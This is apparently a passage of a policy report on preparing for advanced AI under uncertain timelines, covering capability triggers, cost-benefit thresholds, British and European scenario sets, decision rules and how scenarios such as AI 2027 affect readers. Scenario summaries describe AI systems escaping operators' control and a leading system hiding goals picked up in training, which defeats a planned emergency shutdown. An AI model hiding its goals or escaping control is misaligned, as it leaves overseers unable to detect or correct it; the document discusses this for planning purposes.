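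Their own sorting of policies is more helpful. Measures that are useful on any timeline include building expertise in government, a system for tracking what AI can do, and a forum where governments can discuss it. Governments should also fund research, training and infrastructure at a steady rate, because stopping and restarting is expensive. Aggressive near-term safety requirements make sense only if AGI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs only if it is further off. Officials who adopt either should plan to revisit it.

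A measure that would be useful on any timeline can still fail to be ready in time. RAND's review concedes that many of the preparations it recommends would come too late under the shortest credible timelines. It concludes that governments should start immediately and prioritize what they can do quickly.

If a policy depends on the arrival date, a new forecast also changes the latest date the policy can start. A two-year programme has to start by mid-2028 if the automated coder arrives in mid-2030, but should have started by mid-2026 if the coder arrives in mid-2028. A government that has missed the date can look for a cruder version of the policy that takes less time to prepare. For example, inspectors could check that data centres are switched off, which would be much harder on the companies but need far less new equipment.

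A later forecast is not a good reason to cancel the programme either. Kokotajlo moved his forecast for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, then brought it forward in 2026. A government that had acted on both changes would have let its engineers go and then had to rehire them. It could instead pay for design and testing straight away, which is relatively cheap, and use the forecasts to decide when to start mass production. Mowshowitz similarly thinks any plan is bad if it needs more time than an arrival in 2027 would leave, or if it depends on everything happening in 2027 and has no fallback.

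### Triggers instead of dates

Governments can tie a policy to a trigger instead of choosing a date. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering any plan that assumes a late arrival once AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. They would tie security measures to what AI systems have been shown to do, because a model that helps design a dangerous pathogen is a problem as soon as it exists. Layoffs can trigger help for workers, as in the bookkeeper example.

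A trigger is useful only if it goes off early enough, and the same trigger gives less warning when AI progresses faster. Suppose the government will act when AI makes programmers five times as fast. Under the August numbers, the extra speed, measured in multiples of normal speed, then has to grow from 4 to 19 before there is an automated coder. If it doubles every five months, the government gets about 11 months' warning. If it doubles every three and a half months, which is also plausible according to the August update, the warning shrinks to about eight months.

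A two-year programme would need a much earlier trigger. If the extra speed doubles every five months, it is about 0.7 two years before an automated coder, so the government would have to act when programmers were 1.7 times as fast. Kokotajlo thought they had passed that point by August 2026. The programme therefore can't wait for a trigger. The government could instead build and test the equipment in advance and use a trigger only to decide when to install it.

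Somebody also has to check the trigger often. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrived in the late 2020s. At 1.9 times the earlier rate, almost two years' worth of progress at the old pace could happen between annual checks.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, contains a trigger of this kind. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the trigger has two conditions. Overall progress must be at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating that research. In a document for its planned share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on its report, concluded from the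 report and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

The evidence allows either reading because METR's estimate of 1.9 is just under 2 and its confidence interval extends well to both sides. A trigger set at exactly 2 needs a rule for measurements this close and a decision about who applies it. Here the company has the data, chose what to redact and will decide whether its own threshold applies. Mother Jones notes that outside evaluators such as METR have access only when the companies allow it. Cotra herself said the public debate most urgently needed more and better concrete evidence.

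Sarma and colleagues are wary of indicators that automatically trigger a response. AI systems have passed professional examinations and beaten benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, but no single achievement changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people argue about their significance when AI reaches them. Sarma and colleagues would therefore use indicators to structure regular reviews rather than to commit governments to particular actions.

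But a review can lead only to another review. If AI progresses quickly, arguing about whether a threshold matters uses up the warning time it was supposed to provide. One compromise is a trigger that requires a named official, within 30 days, either to use the prepared response or to publish an explanation for not using it. The official can still judge the context but can't ignore the trigger.

### Acting early because the costs are unequal

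Some people argue that governments don't need to know when advanced AI will arrive, because preparing too late is so much worse than preparing too early. If it arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If governments prepare now and it doesn't arrive until 2050, they will have spent some money sooner than they needed to, on experts and test equipment that are useful anyway.

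On this argument, if acting costs *C* and would avoid a loss of *L*, a government should act when the probability of that loss is greater than *C*/*L*. For a $5 billion programme that would avoid a $500 billion loss, the threshold is 1 per cent.

Suppose the government can start its two-year programme in January 2027 or wait until January 2029, so the equipment is ready in 2029 or 2031. The relevant probability is that the automated coder arrives between those two dates, because only then does starting earlier help. Both versions are late if it arrives before 2029, and both are in time if it arrives after 2031.

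Say there is a 25 per cent chance of that, and a 10 per cent chance that a lack of equipment would then cause the loss. Multiplying these gives 2.5 per cent, which is above the threshold, so the government should start now. If new evidence makes an arrival before 2029 much more likely and reduces the chance of an arrival in between to 5 per cent, the result falls to 0.5 per cent, which is below the threshold. Shorter timelines can therefore weaken the case for a slow measure, unless something else delays the milestone. They strengthen the case for measures that would be ready in a few months.

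The counterargument is that premature rules also do harm. Besides favouring large companies, they could, as Sarma and colleagues point out, concentrate power in a few laboratories by restricting openly released models and prevent people from using AI for defence. These harms are diffuse and slow to appear, whereas a disaster that the government failed to prepare for is easy to see. Officials who count only visible losses will therefore underestimate *C*.

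The rule is also unreliable when the possible loss is very large. If *L* is $1,000 trillion, a $5 billion programme passes at a probability of 1 in 200,000. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe that precisely, so a government could use the rule to justify almost any precaution.

But a precaution can also make the catastrophe more likely, so a large *L* doesn't justify every measure. Marsh worries, for example, that very secure data centres, which protect models from theft, could also help a company hide an intelligence explosion. If a rule lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000 in one way and raises it by 1 in 5,000 in another, it does more harm than good, and a larger *L* increases the net harm.

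The argument from unequal costs is most convincing for measures that governments can easily reverse. If research on verification turns out to be premature, they can stop paying for it and keep the prototypes. A licensing system that only large companies can afford is harder to undo, because those companies will lobby to keep it.

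## Testing proposals across a set of different futures

A policy can be ready in time and still be wrong for the circumstances. Suppose a government trains bookkeepers to supervise the AI systems that now do the accounts. The trainees will find jobs if businesses keep people in charge and use AI to take on more work, but most will have trained for a job that hardly exists if businesses let the AI work alone. Either outcome is possible with equally capable AI arriving in the same year.

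An analyst who writes only one of these stories may not notice that the training scheme depends on that story. Testing the same policy in a set of scenarios can show where it fails or does harm. The findings depend heavily on which futures the analysts include.

### Building a set

GO-Science, the British government's science office, built its first set of scenarios in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. The team first looked for critical uncertainties, meaning factors that matter greatly to AI's future and that nobody can predict well. They chose five: how capable AI would be, who would control and have access to it, how safe it would be, how much people would use it, and how well countries would cooperate. For each one, they described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030.

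Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties give 2⁵, or 32, combinations. The British team compared each outcome with every other and threw out the combinations that seemed incoherent. An analyst might decide, for example, that people wouldn't rely heavily on AI that can't do much. That judgement removes eight combinations, because the other three uncertainties each have two possible outcomes. The team cut the list to 13, and experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

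This technique, called morphological analysis, makes analysts consider combinations of outcomes they would not otherwise have thought of. But if they wrongly judge one pair of outcomes to be incompatible, they discard a quarter of the possible futures.

The scenarios in GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) are "policy off", meaning that they include no new action by the British government. If a scenario already included a rule on openly released models, officials couldn't tell what difference their own rule would make. GO-Science acknowledges that a government is unlikely to do nothing until 2030.

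The team also deliberately left out any largely benign future, because most of the experts thought governments would have to act to manage the risks. This makes intervention look better than it should, because the drawbacks of an unnecessary policy are clearest in a future that would have gone well without it. The 2026 edition partly corrects this by adding a more hopeful scenario.

### The five British futures of 2026

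For the new edition, GO-Science kept most of the uncertainties but separated job losses from adoption, since businesses can use AI widely either to help workers or to replace them. Each future has a score from 1 to 5 on each of the six uncertainties. The scores are relative to what seemed plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means much better AI than in 2026.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
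|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 as companies run into limits on compute, data and current model designs. AI writes nearly all code but struggles with open-ended work, and mostly junior staff lose their jobs. Open Frontier has equally capable AI, but openly released models almost match the best private ones. More countries can compete and prices stay low, but criminals get the same tools, and AI systems sometimes escape their operators' control.

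In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote worker can do, but people still supervise most tasks. New jobs appear, unemployment stays stable, and Britain's allies agree on safety standards after some dangerous incidents. In Transformation Economy, AI is equally capable, but two American companies dominate the market and employers mostly use those companies' systems to replace staff. Only half of those replaced find other work, and much of the profit leaves Britain.

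In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks from 2029. The leading system has picked up hidden goals during training, much like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. Its operators are racing China, so they dismiss the warning signs and let it control critical systems.

The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios are useful to compare because AI is equally capable in both. But five of their six scores differ, so if a policy works in one and fails in the other, officials still have to work out which differences caused that.

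### How departments can use them

GO-Science recommends three exercises. In backcasting, officials describe the future they want in 2030 and work backwards to the steps needed to reach it, separating what Britain controls from what it can only influence. In a stress test, they consider a policy in each of the five futures and ask what would help or hinder it, who would gain or lose, and what they should start, stop or change now. They can also test a plan against shocks, such as a safety check that fails because nobody can evaluate a general-purpose system across all its uses.

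A stress test of the bookkeepers' training scheme might show that a small scheme would be enough in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, where accountants and other office workers lose jobs but only a few new ones appear, some of them in auditing AI. The scheme would work well in Augmented Growth, because people there direct teams of AI systems. In Transformation Economy, the new jobs mostly require manual skill or human contact, so the bookkeepers would have done better to train as carers or builders.

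The scheme could even do harm in Take-Off, where people approve AI recommendations they no longer understand. A qualified supervisor's signature there would make a dangerous system look safe. The government could fix part of the problem by paying for training in whatever jobs are available instead of choosing the course in advance, but it would need a different policy for Take-Off.

The evidence that departments use the scenarios comes mostly from GO-Science itself, which reports wide use and regular demand. Thirteen government bodies sent people to workshops to help write the 2026 edition, but their attendance does not show that they test policies with the scenarios.

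The most detailed example comes from the Department of Health and Social Care. Its team chose the scenarios Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extended them into the future, and adapted the uncertainties to health care. For example, the uncertainty about global cooperation came to include whether Britain would build its own AI or buy it. The team then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others, and used the transcripts to revise the scenarios. GO-Science doesn't name any policy that the department changed as a result.

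The department left out the two slower futures because it thought the important question was how the health service would use advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. Leaving them out saves time, but a hospital plan could pass all three tests and still waste money if AI never became good enough to do the work.

### Five futures and twenty policies for Europe

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the European think tank, built its set mainly around two questions. One is whether AI that automates research leads to rapid progress, and the other is whether a single actor or many competing ones control the most advanced systems. CFG's *The future of AI* gives each of the five futures two endings:

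- **Plateau:** AI runs into technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications.
- **Big AI:** A few companies control very capable AI agents.
- **Arms Race:** The United States and China compete, and safety suffers.
- **Diplomacy:** A serious incident, or credible evidence of catastrophic risk, leads governments to negotiate.
- **Takeoff:** AI systems fully automate their own development.

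The two endings of Plateau show how the same policy can help or harm. Both begin in 2027 with a company betting everything on one huge training run. In one ending, the run disappoints, AI shares collapse, and cheap open models keep spreading to doctors, programmers and small businesses. In the other, the run succeeds and a rival soon releases an equally good open model with built-in protections. By December, hackers have removed the protections, and a wave of automated cyberattacks follows. A ban on publishing such models would protect people in the second ending but deprive them of cheap, useful AI in the first. Governments in the story pass a ban in 2028, after copies have spread across the internet.

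CFG's *AI Preparedness* uses the five futures to choose policies for Europe. Seven CFG staff members separately reviewed more than 40 candidate policies. They scored each for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty, noted the futures in which it would be especially valuable or might backfire, and picked their ten favourites. If at least three of them saw a serious downside to a policy in some future, CFG flagged it as potentially controversial but could still keep it.

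Twenty policies passed the test. The six most urgent are a single European capital market, hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, special zones where companies can build data centres quickly, AI-powered cyber defence, research on making models harder to misuse, and basic research on AI safety. CFG considers the capital market critical in Big AI and Arms Race, where European companies would need huge investments, and useful but less urgent in Plateau. Although the reform would be useful in every scenario, CFG rates it as very difficult, with low political feasibility.

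A bigger weakness of the scoring is that CFG's staff rated each policy separately, even though CFG warns governments against adopting only some of them because they depend on one another. For example, a proposed "CERN for AI", a large public research institution, would need the computing power from the special zones. The institution's rating might no longer apply if Europe built it without the zones. CFG acknowledges that its method doesn't capture these dependencies and that the scores rest on judgement.

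### Having a language model rewrite the story

Seven colleagues are also a narrow group to judge how a policy would affect everyone else. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) asked the public instead. They started from 50 ways in which generative AI could harm the news environment, drawn from the stories that Kieslich and colleagues had collected from European participants. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 write three short stories about each harm, set in the United States in 2029. They then gave it the text of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which imposes transparency duties on certain AI systems, and had it rewrite each story as if that law were in force.

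The researchers dropped 11 harms that the model couldn't depict reliably, which left 117 pairs of stories. They recruited 234 Americans online and had six people rate each pair. The raters scored the harm from 1 to 5 on severity, plausibility, how many people it could affect, and how specific it was to vulnerable groups. For each pair, three of the six raters read the rewritten version first.

With the law in force, average severity fell by 0.38 from 3.66, and the rating for the number of people affected fell by 0.23 from 3.79. Plausibility hardly changed. Severity fell by 0.63 for harms to workers and by 0.56 for political harms, but did not change significantly for security or social cohesion. This pattern makes sense because labeling AI-written content does little to prevent hacking.

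GPT-4 often wrote the law's success into the story. In one original story, an AI system invents a scandal that forces a candidate out of the race. In the rewritten version, the article carries an "AI-generated" label and readers all pay attention to the fact-checkers. Anyone would rate that version as less severe, but the ratings don't measure whether publishers would add the label or whether readers would care, which is what a legislator needs to know. The experiment also had no comparison in which GPT-4 rewrote the stories under an irrelevant law, so some of the improvement may come from telling the model that somebody has acted.

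Human ratings are also slow to collect, so Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, had a language model rate policies instead, which let them test combinations. Members of the public had suggested 31 measures for political manipulation alone, which can be combined in more than 2 billion ways. A computer program searched for good combinations by mixing the best ones found so far and making occasional random changes. It scored them on perceived harm reduction, cost as judged by the researchers, and public support.

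The recommendations depended on how much weight each criterion received. With equal weights, the program usually chose one or two measures. When only harm reduction counted, it chose 11 on average, often including some that the researchers considered illegal or impossible, such as a ban on using AI to misrepresent the facts.

People had barely agreed about the original stories, with a reliability score of 0.07, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The researchers therefore checked the model against about 36 ratings for each of 18 stories, enough for individual differences to partly cancel out. The model's severity ratings correlated at 0.79 with the human ratings, so it can apparently predict how severe the average person will find a story. However, Barnett and colleagues point out that perceived harm is not the same as actual harm. Policymakers have not yet tried the method.

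Each of these stories starts from a specific harm, and none deliberately varies how capable AI is or how well countries cooperate, so they are not a set of scenarios in the British sense. Officials could use an AI model to draft a version of each British future with their policy in force. Experts would then have to check the drafts for the unsupported assumption that everyone obeys the law.

### Average, worst case and regret

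Once a policy has a score in each future, someone has to decide how to combine the scores. The table scores three imaginary policies in three of the British futures. The scores are invented and run from 0 (disastrous for Britain) to 10 (excellent).

- **Fast adoption** subsidises AI everywhere, including in critical systems such as the power grid.
- **Licensing** requires government approval for every powerful AI system, which slows adoption.
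- **Partial adoption** subsidises AI but keeps it out of critical systems.

| Policy | Slow Burn | Augmented Growth | Take-Off | Average | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adoption | 8 | 10 | 0 | **6** | 0 | 6 |
| Licensing | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | **4** | 5 |
| Partial adoption | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5.3 | 3 | **3** |

Regret is the difference between a policy's score and the best score available in the same future. The best score in Slow Burn is 8, so licensing, which scores 4, has a regret of 4. Its regret is 5 in Augmented Growth and zero in Take-Off.

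Fast adoption has the best average score, licensing has the best worst-case score, and partial adoption has the smallest maximum regret. All three criteria are reasonable, so officials could agree on every number in the table and still choose different policies.

Taking the average treats the three futures as equally likely and lets a very good result make up for a disaster. Looking only at the worst score makes sense if a disaster would be irreversible, but it would favour licensing even if everyone thought Take-Off had a one in a million chance. Minimising regret avoids both extremes, but the result can depend on options that nobody wants. If someone adds a total ban on AI, which scores 0, 0 and 10, the best score in Take-Off becomes 10 and partial adoption's largest regret rises to 7. Licensing's largest regret stays at 5, so licensing now wins. Whoever draws up the list of options can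 therefore influence the choice.

Partial adoption also scores no better in any future than tossing a coin between fast adoption and licensing, which would give average scores of 6, 7.5 and 3. So although partial adoption may feel like a safe compromise, it never has a higher expected score than both of the other options, whatever probabilities someone gives the three futures. This depends on the exact scores, and one more point for partial adoption in Augmented Growth would change it.

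### Low-regret measures

Policy documents usually use "low-regret" more loosely, to describe a measure that costs little, or is useful anyway, if the danger never arrives. The 2023 British scenario set suggested three areas for such measures: reducing bias in AI models, teaching people to use AI safely, and strengthening international collaboration.

Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, made 23 low-regret recommendations for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They were responding to the July request from AI company employees for ways to control the pace of automated AI research. They found some evidence that companies were getting closer to full automation, but thought that the resulting acceleration and its risks were much less well understood. They therefore looked for policies that meet five criteria:

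- They target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- They slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- They cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely.
- They don't systematically put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- They don't create a regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

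The recommendations include giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI evaluation body, at least $84 million a year, and building a data centre so that outsiders can fully verify what it does. They also include better defences against cyberattacks and biological threats, tighter export controls on chip-making equipment, and enough electricity for AI.

The third criterion covers only the regret of having done too much, while the largest regret in the table also includes the regret of having done too little. A small measure can therefore meet the criterion easily and still leave a country badly unprepared. Fist and colleagues acknowledge this for the evaluation body, which they think would probably need far more than $84 million to manage a response to automated AI research.

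Whether a measure is low-regret also depends on which futures an analyst considers. Better cyber defence would help in all five British futures. Export controls are harder to judge. They could preserve America's lead in an arms race, but the smuggling that Marsh worries about would matter most if the United States and China wanted to verify a joint slowdown. Fist and colleagues recommend both tighter controls and joint work with China on verification. A government could do both, but it should check whether the controls would undermine the joint work.

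### Missing futures, missing probabilities and mild policies

If the table had no column for Take-Off, fast adoption would win under all three rules. The people who choose the futures can therefore determine which policy wins before anyone scores the policies, and a government may prefer to leave out a future in which its favourite policy would be a disaster.

GO-Science did include a scenario, Take-Off, that could end in an existential threat. But in Take-Off, AI overtakes experts in 2029, while the AI Futures Project's forecasters now see roughly even odds of this happening before 2028. A safeguard that took effect in mid-2028 would be in time for Take-Off but too late if AI overtook experts before 2028. Departments could address this by rerunning Take-Off with an earlier date.

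The five scenarios also leave out a less dramatic future in which AI is very capable but adoption is slow, although Narayanan and Kapoor expect even powerful AI to spread gradually. GO-Science acknowledges that it generally assumed more capable AI would lead to more adoption, and that this could be wrong. The 2023 set included such a future, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which GO-Science scored 5 for capability and only 2 for use. A department that is counting on AI to cut its staffing costs would benefit from adding that scenario back.

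GO-Science deliberately gives its five futures no probabilities, arguing that calculating them can't resolve this kind of uncertainty. The futures also overlap, since the real one may mix several of them or move from one to another, so their probabilities needn't add up to 100 per cent. But officials choosing a policy will still weigh the futures somehow. If they count all five equally, they give slow progress a weight of 40 per cent only because two of the five futures are slow.

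A rough probability is often enough to choose a policy. Suppose officials using the invented table want the highest expected score and think Slow Burn and Augmented Growth are equally likely. They should choose fast adoption if the chance of Take-Off is below about 43 per cent, and licensing if it is above. Two officials who put that chance at 10 and 30 per cent don't need to settle their disagreement, because both would choose fast adoption.

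The hardest objection to answer is that testing policies against a set of futures favours mild ones. A plan for shutting down data centres in an emergency would be useless in CFG's Plateau scenario but might be the only thing that matters in Takeoff. Requiring policies to do well in every future would exclude such a plan, and twenty policies that each help a little may not be nearly enough. CFG acknowledges that its list may omit important measures that suit only one future. CFG could reply that a CERN for AI and a single capital market are hardly mild, but neither would stop a dangerous AI system.

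Governments can prepare a severe measure now and use it only if they need to. Fist and colleagues propose setting thresholds for the most dangerous kinds of automated AI research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute to safety research or to serving customers. A trigger like this makes a severe measure much less burdensome in the futures that don't require it.

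In the invented table, fast adoption combined with a well-prepared emergency shutdown might score 7, 9 and 5. Its average would be 7, its worst score 5 and its largest regret 1, so it would beat the three original policies on every rule. But the 5 depends on officials realising in time that they are in Take-Off. In the British story, the AI hides its goals, the incidents look unrelated and the repairs seem to work. If nobody orders the shutdown, the 5 becomes a 0, and the government has paid for equipment it never used. The government would therefore also need people who can detect a deceptive AI system, and the authority to act on what they find.

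## How scenarios affect readers and governments

Most scenario writers want to influence what people do as well as find flaws in proposals. *AI 2027* clearly got attention, but attention does not always change minds, or lead to new laws when it does. Experiments with shorter texts suggest that reading about AI risks shifts people's views a little. There is very little evidence that a scenario has led a government to make a decision it would not otherwise have made.

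### Who read AI 2027

A few weeks after *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that almost a million people had visited the website and 166,000 had watched their interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Team members had given talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists. By August 2026, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* put the number of readers in the millions, without explaining the figure.

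These visitor counts include people who left after the first paragraph, so they overstate how many read the whole story. But some readers clearly engaged with it. Jan Kulveit bet $800 against the team's $100 that *AI 2027* would turn out less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 post. A reader called Yitzi wrote an alternative in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade.

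Even a widely read story may not make AI a national priority. *AI 2027* predicts that only 4 per cent of Americans will name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2027 Gallup poll. When a YouTube host called this too low, the team replied that the poll's results are hard to shift. A month earlier, only 1 per cent had named climate change, although many people worry about it.

The most prominent known reader is the American vice president, JD Vance. In May 2025, Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo for his *New York Times* podcast in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Vance, a later guest, told Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," according to a machine-made transcript of his episode, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*. He did not name the paper, but he almost certainly meant *AI 2027*.

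Later reports gave this remark more weight. In July 2026 tportal, a Croatian news site drawing on the *Washington Post*, wrote that Vance had read *AI 2027* and that it all seriously worried him. In the transcript, he said he was worried just after describing teenagers who grow attached to chatbots, bank accounts that nobody can keep secure, and AI that disrupts communications from space. He was fairly relaxed about jobs. He pointed out that cash machines had not put bank tellers out of work, and expected AI to give truck drivers better hours and higher wages. The paper evidently had not persuaded him that AI would soon be able to do everyone's job.

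### What experiments show about beliefs

Scenario writers often assume that people will take a danger more seriously if they think it is close. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this assumption in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults. Participants read that experts expected AI and robots to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. Three groups were each given a different date for this (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a control group was given no date.

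UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that people given any of the dates were modestly more worried about unemployment than the control group, but their support for retraining or a universal basic income barely changed. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 600 people, enough to detect a fairly small effect.

Only the 2060 date raised worry about job loss by a statistically significant amount. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more believable than the earlier dates. But this doesn't establish that the 2060 date worried people more than the 2026 date, since one of two nearly equal effects can be statistically significant while the other is not. It is safer to conclude that a nearer date did not make people noticeably more worried or more willing to support new policies. People who have since seen AI do part of their own job might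 react differently.

Vivid details seem to make readers slightly more concerned about AI risks. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study led by Tabi Ward in which 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about one AI risk, such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or the design of chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other gave statistics. Concern rose after every story, but it rose more after those about a single victim.

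The difference between the versions was tiny, with a regression coefficient of 0.06 and a standard error of 0.03 (p = 0.016). Participants rated the single-victim stories as more vivid, which statistically accounted for the effect. Because every participant read a story, some of the overall rise may have come from answering the same questions twice. The most persuasive story was the only hypothetical one, about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. This result is mildly encouraging for scenario writers, but it rests on one story out of several.

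Studies with weaker designs tend to report larger effects. *Effective AI Outreach* reports a pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, 79 per cent said they had become more concerned and 80 per cent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. But people who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for. Measuring their views before and after, as Ward did, is more reliable than asking them whether they have changed their minds.

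None of these experiments used a scenario as long as *AI 2027*, but an older test used full essays. It was run on Slate Star Codex, a blog by Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. In *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), the blog's readers became more concerned about AI risk by an average of 0.5 points on a 10-point scale, and about 70 per cent said they had finished everything they were given. However, the essays made arguments rather than telling a dated story about characters, and people who read long blog posts for fun are probably unusually patient.

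Experts may react differently from the public. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly assigned each to read one of four passages, including a vivid scenario from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. With about 28 experts per passage, the comparison can reliably detect only large effects. The survey is more informative about what the experts already believed. Those least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophic risks. Reading about the risks might have made the others more worried, or worried people might have read more about them.

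A better test would separate the effect of the story from the effect of the claims in it. *The As-If Machine* (2026) used a suitable design to study attitudes to science funding. One group spent about six minutes using an AI system to write a personalised story about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of funding cuts. A second group read a ready-made story about a girl whose cancer was cured. A third group used the same AI system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

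An experiment on *AI 2027* could have one group read the full scenario, a second read a plain summary of its forecasts and arguments, and a third read an equally long story about something else. If the first two groups changed their views by the same amount, the story would have added nothing to the effect of the summary. The researchers should also survey all three groups again six months later to see whether the changes last, since laws usually take months or longer to pass.

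### Whether policy changed

In the same interview, Douthat asked Vance whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He feared that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI".

The vice president treated a pause as an open question, which could please people who hope for one, but he immediately thought of China, which could dismay them. His answer can't show what *AI 2027* changed in his thinking, because nobody had asked him the same question before he read it.

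Vance's unease has not obviously changed the administration's policy. In September, Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) contrasted his worries about some uses of AI with the administration's push for deregulation and new data centres. The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (2026) noted in June that it wasn't clear how his thinking might translate into policy, and quoted Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School, who believed no country had a well-thought-out plan for AI's effects on the workforce.

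Kokotajlo's Senate testimony shows that legislators wanted to hear from him, perhaps because of *AI 2027*. But the hearing followed a real attack by OpenAI's agents, which would have given senators good reason to hold it even without the scenario. Sarma and colleagues cite *AI 2027* in their review and thank Kokotajlo for feedback. This shows that analysts at RAND, which is close to the government but does not make policy, know the work.

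To show that a scenario influenced a decision, a researcher would need to know what officials had planned before they read it. Suppose a department adds chip tracking to a bill three months after its staff read *AI 2040*. If the agency that enforces export controls had already asked for tracking, the scenario may have made no difference. Earlier drafts and emails would help settle this. So would interviews, though officials may credit a well-known report for something they had already decided to do.

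According to tportal, Kokotajlo expects an American president to panic about AI at some point, and he wants ideas like Plan A to be part of public debate by then. If he is right, a lack of visible influence in 2026 is weak evidence about the scenario's eventual value, but nobody can test this theory of influence until such a panic happens.

### Why detailed stories seem more likely than they are

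Detail can persuade people even when it should make them more doubtful. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran an experiment with 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations.

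An invasion and a suspension together can't be more likely than a suspension alone, because every future with both is also a future with a suspension. But the analysts' average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47 per cent for both together and 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to believe.

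A scenario gives readers reasons to expect the events it describes. Someone who doubts that America will ever pause AI development might find it quite likely that an AI system will shut down a power grid in 2028 and that America will then pause. Each event makes the next one more believable, even though every added event lowers the probability of the whole sequence.

Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely, an effect psychologists explain with the simulation heuristic. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group then gave the candidate it had imagined winning better odds than the other group did.

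Writing several scenarios instead of one may not stop readers from overestimating how likely they are. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described exercises in which experts considered detailed scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada. The outcomes were mutually exclusive, so their probabilities should have added up to at most one, but after thinking through the scenarios, the experts gave probabilities that added up to more. Experts who drew on many different ideas, usually the better forecasters in Tetlock's research, were especially prone to this error, perhaps because they could imagine more ways for each outcome to happen.

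The table gives an invented example. An official estimates how likely AI is to affect office work in different ways by 2030, reads a detailed story about each outcome and makes new estimates. The last column shows the new estimates scaled down to add up to 100 per cent.

| Outcome by the end of 2030 | Before reading | After reading | After, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does most office work | 20% | 35% | 25% |
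| AI helps office workers but replaces few | 50% | 56% | 40% |
| AI barely changes office work | 30% | 49% | 35% |
| Total | 100% | 140% | 100% |

If the official had planned to expand unemployment insurance once her estimate for the first outcome reached 30 per cent, she would now do it by mistake, because all three stories raised her estimates and only part of the rise from 20 to 35 per cent reflects a change in how she compares the outcomes. Rescaling would be accurate only if the stories had inflated every estimate by the same proportion, so it would be better to show her the total and ask her to revise the numbers herself.

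Readers can be right to raise their estimate of a danger after reading a scenario, because people can also underestimate a danger they have never imagined. Sarma and colleagues warn planners against settling on futures that are comfortable and only seem probable. Someone who gave a rapid takeoff a one in a thousand chance without thinking about it may well be closer to the truth after reading *AI 2027*.

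### How to limit the bias

Before reading a scenario, officials can write down their estimate of the probability of the event that matters to the policy, such as the theft of a leading AI model by a foreign government before 2029. They should leave out the story's other details. After reading, they can estimate it again and explain what changed their minds. A good reason would be a new fact about how companies protect their models, rather than a memorable scene with Chinese spies.

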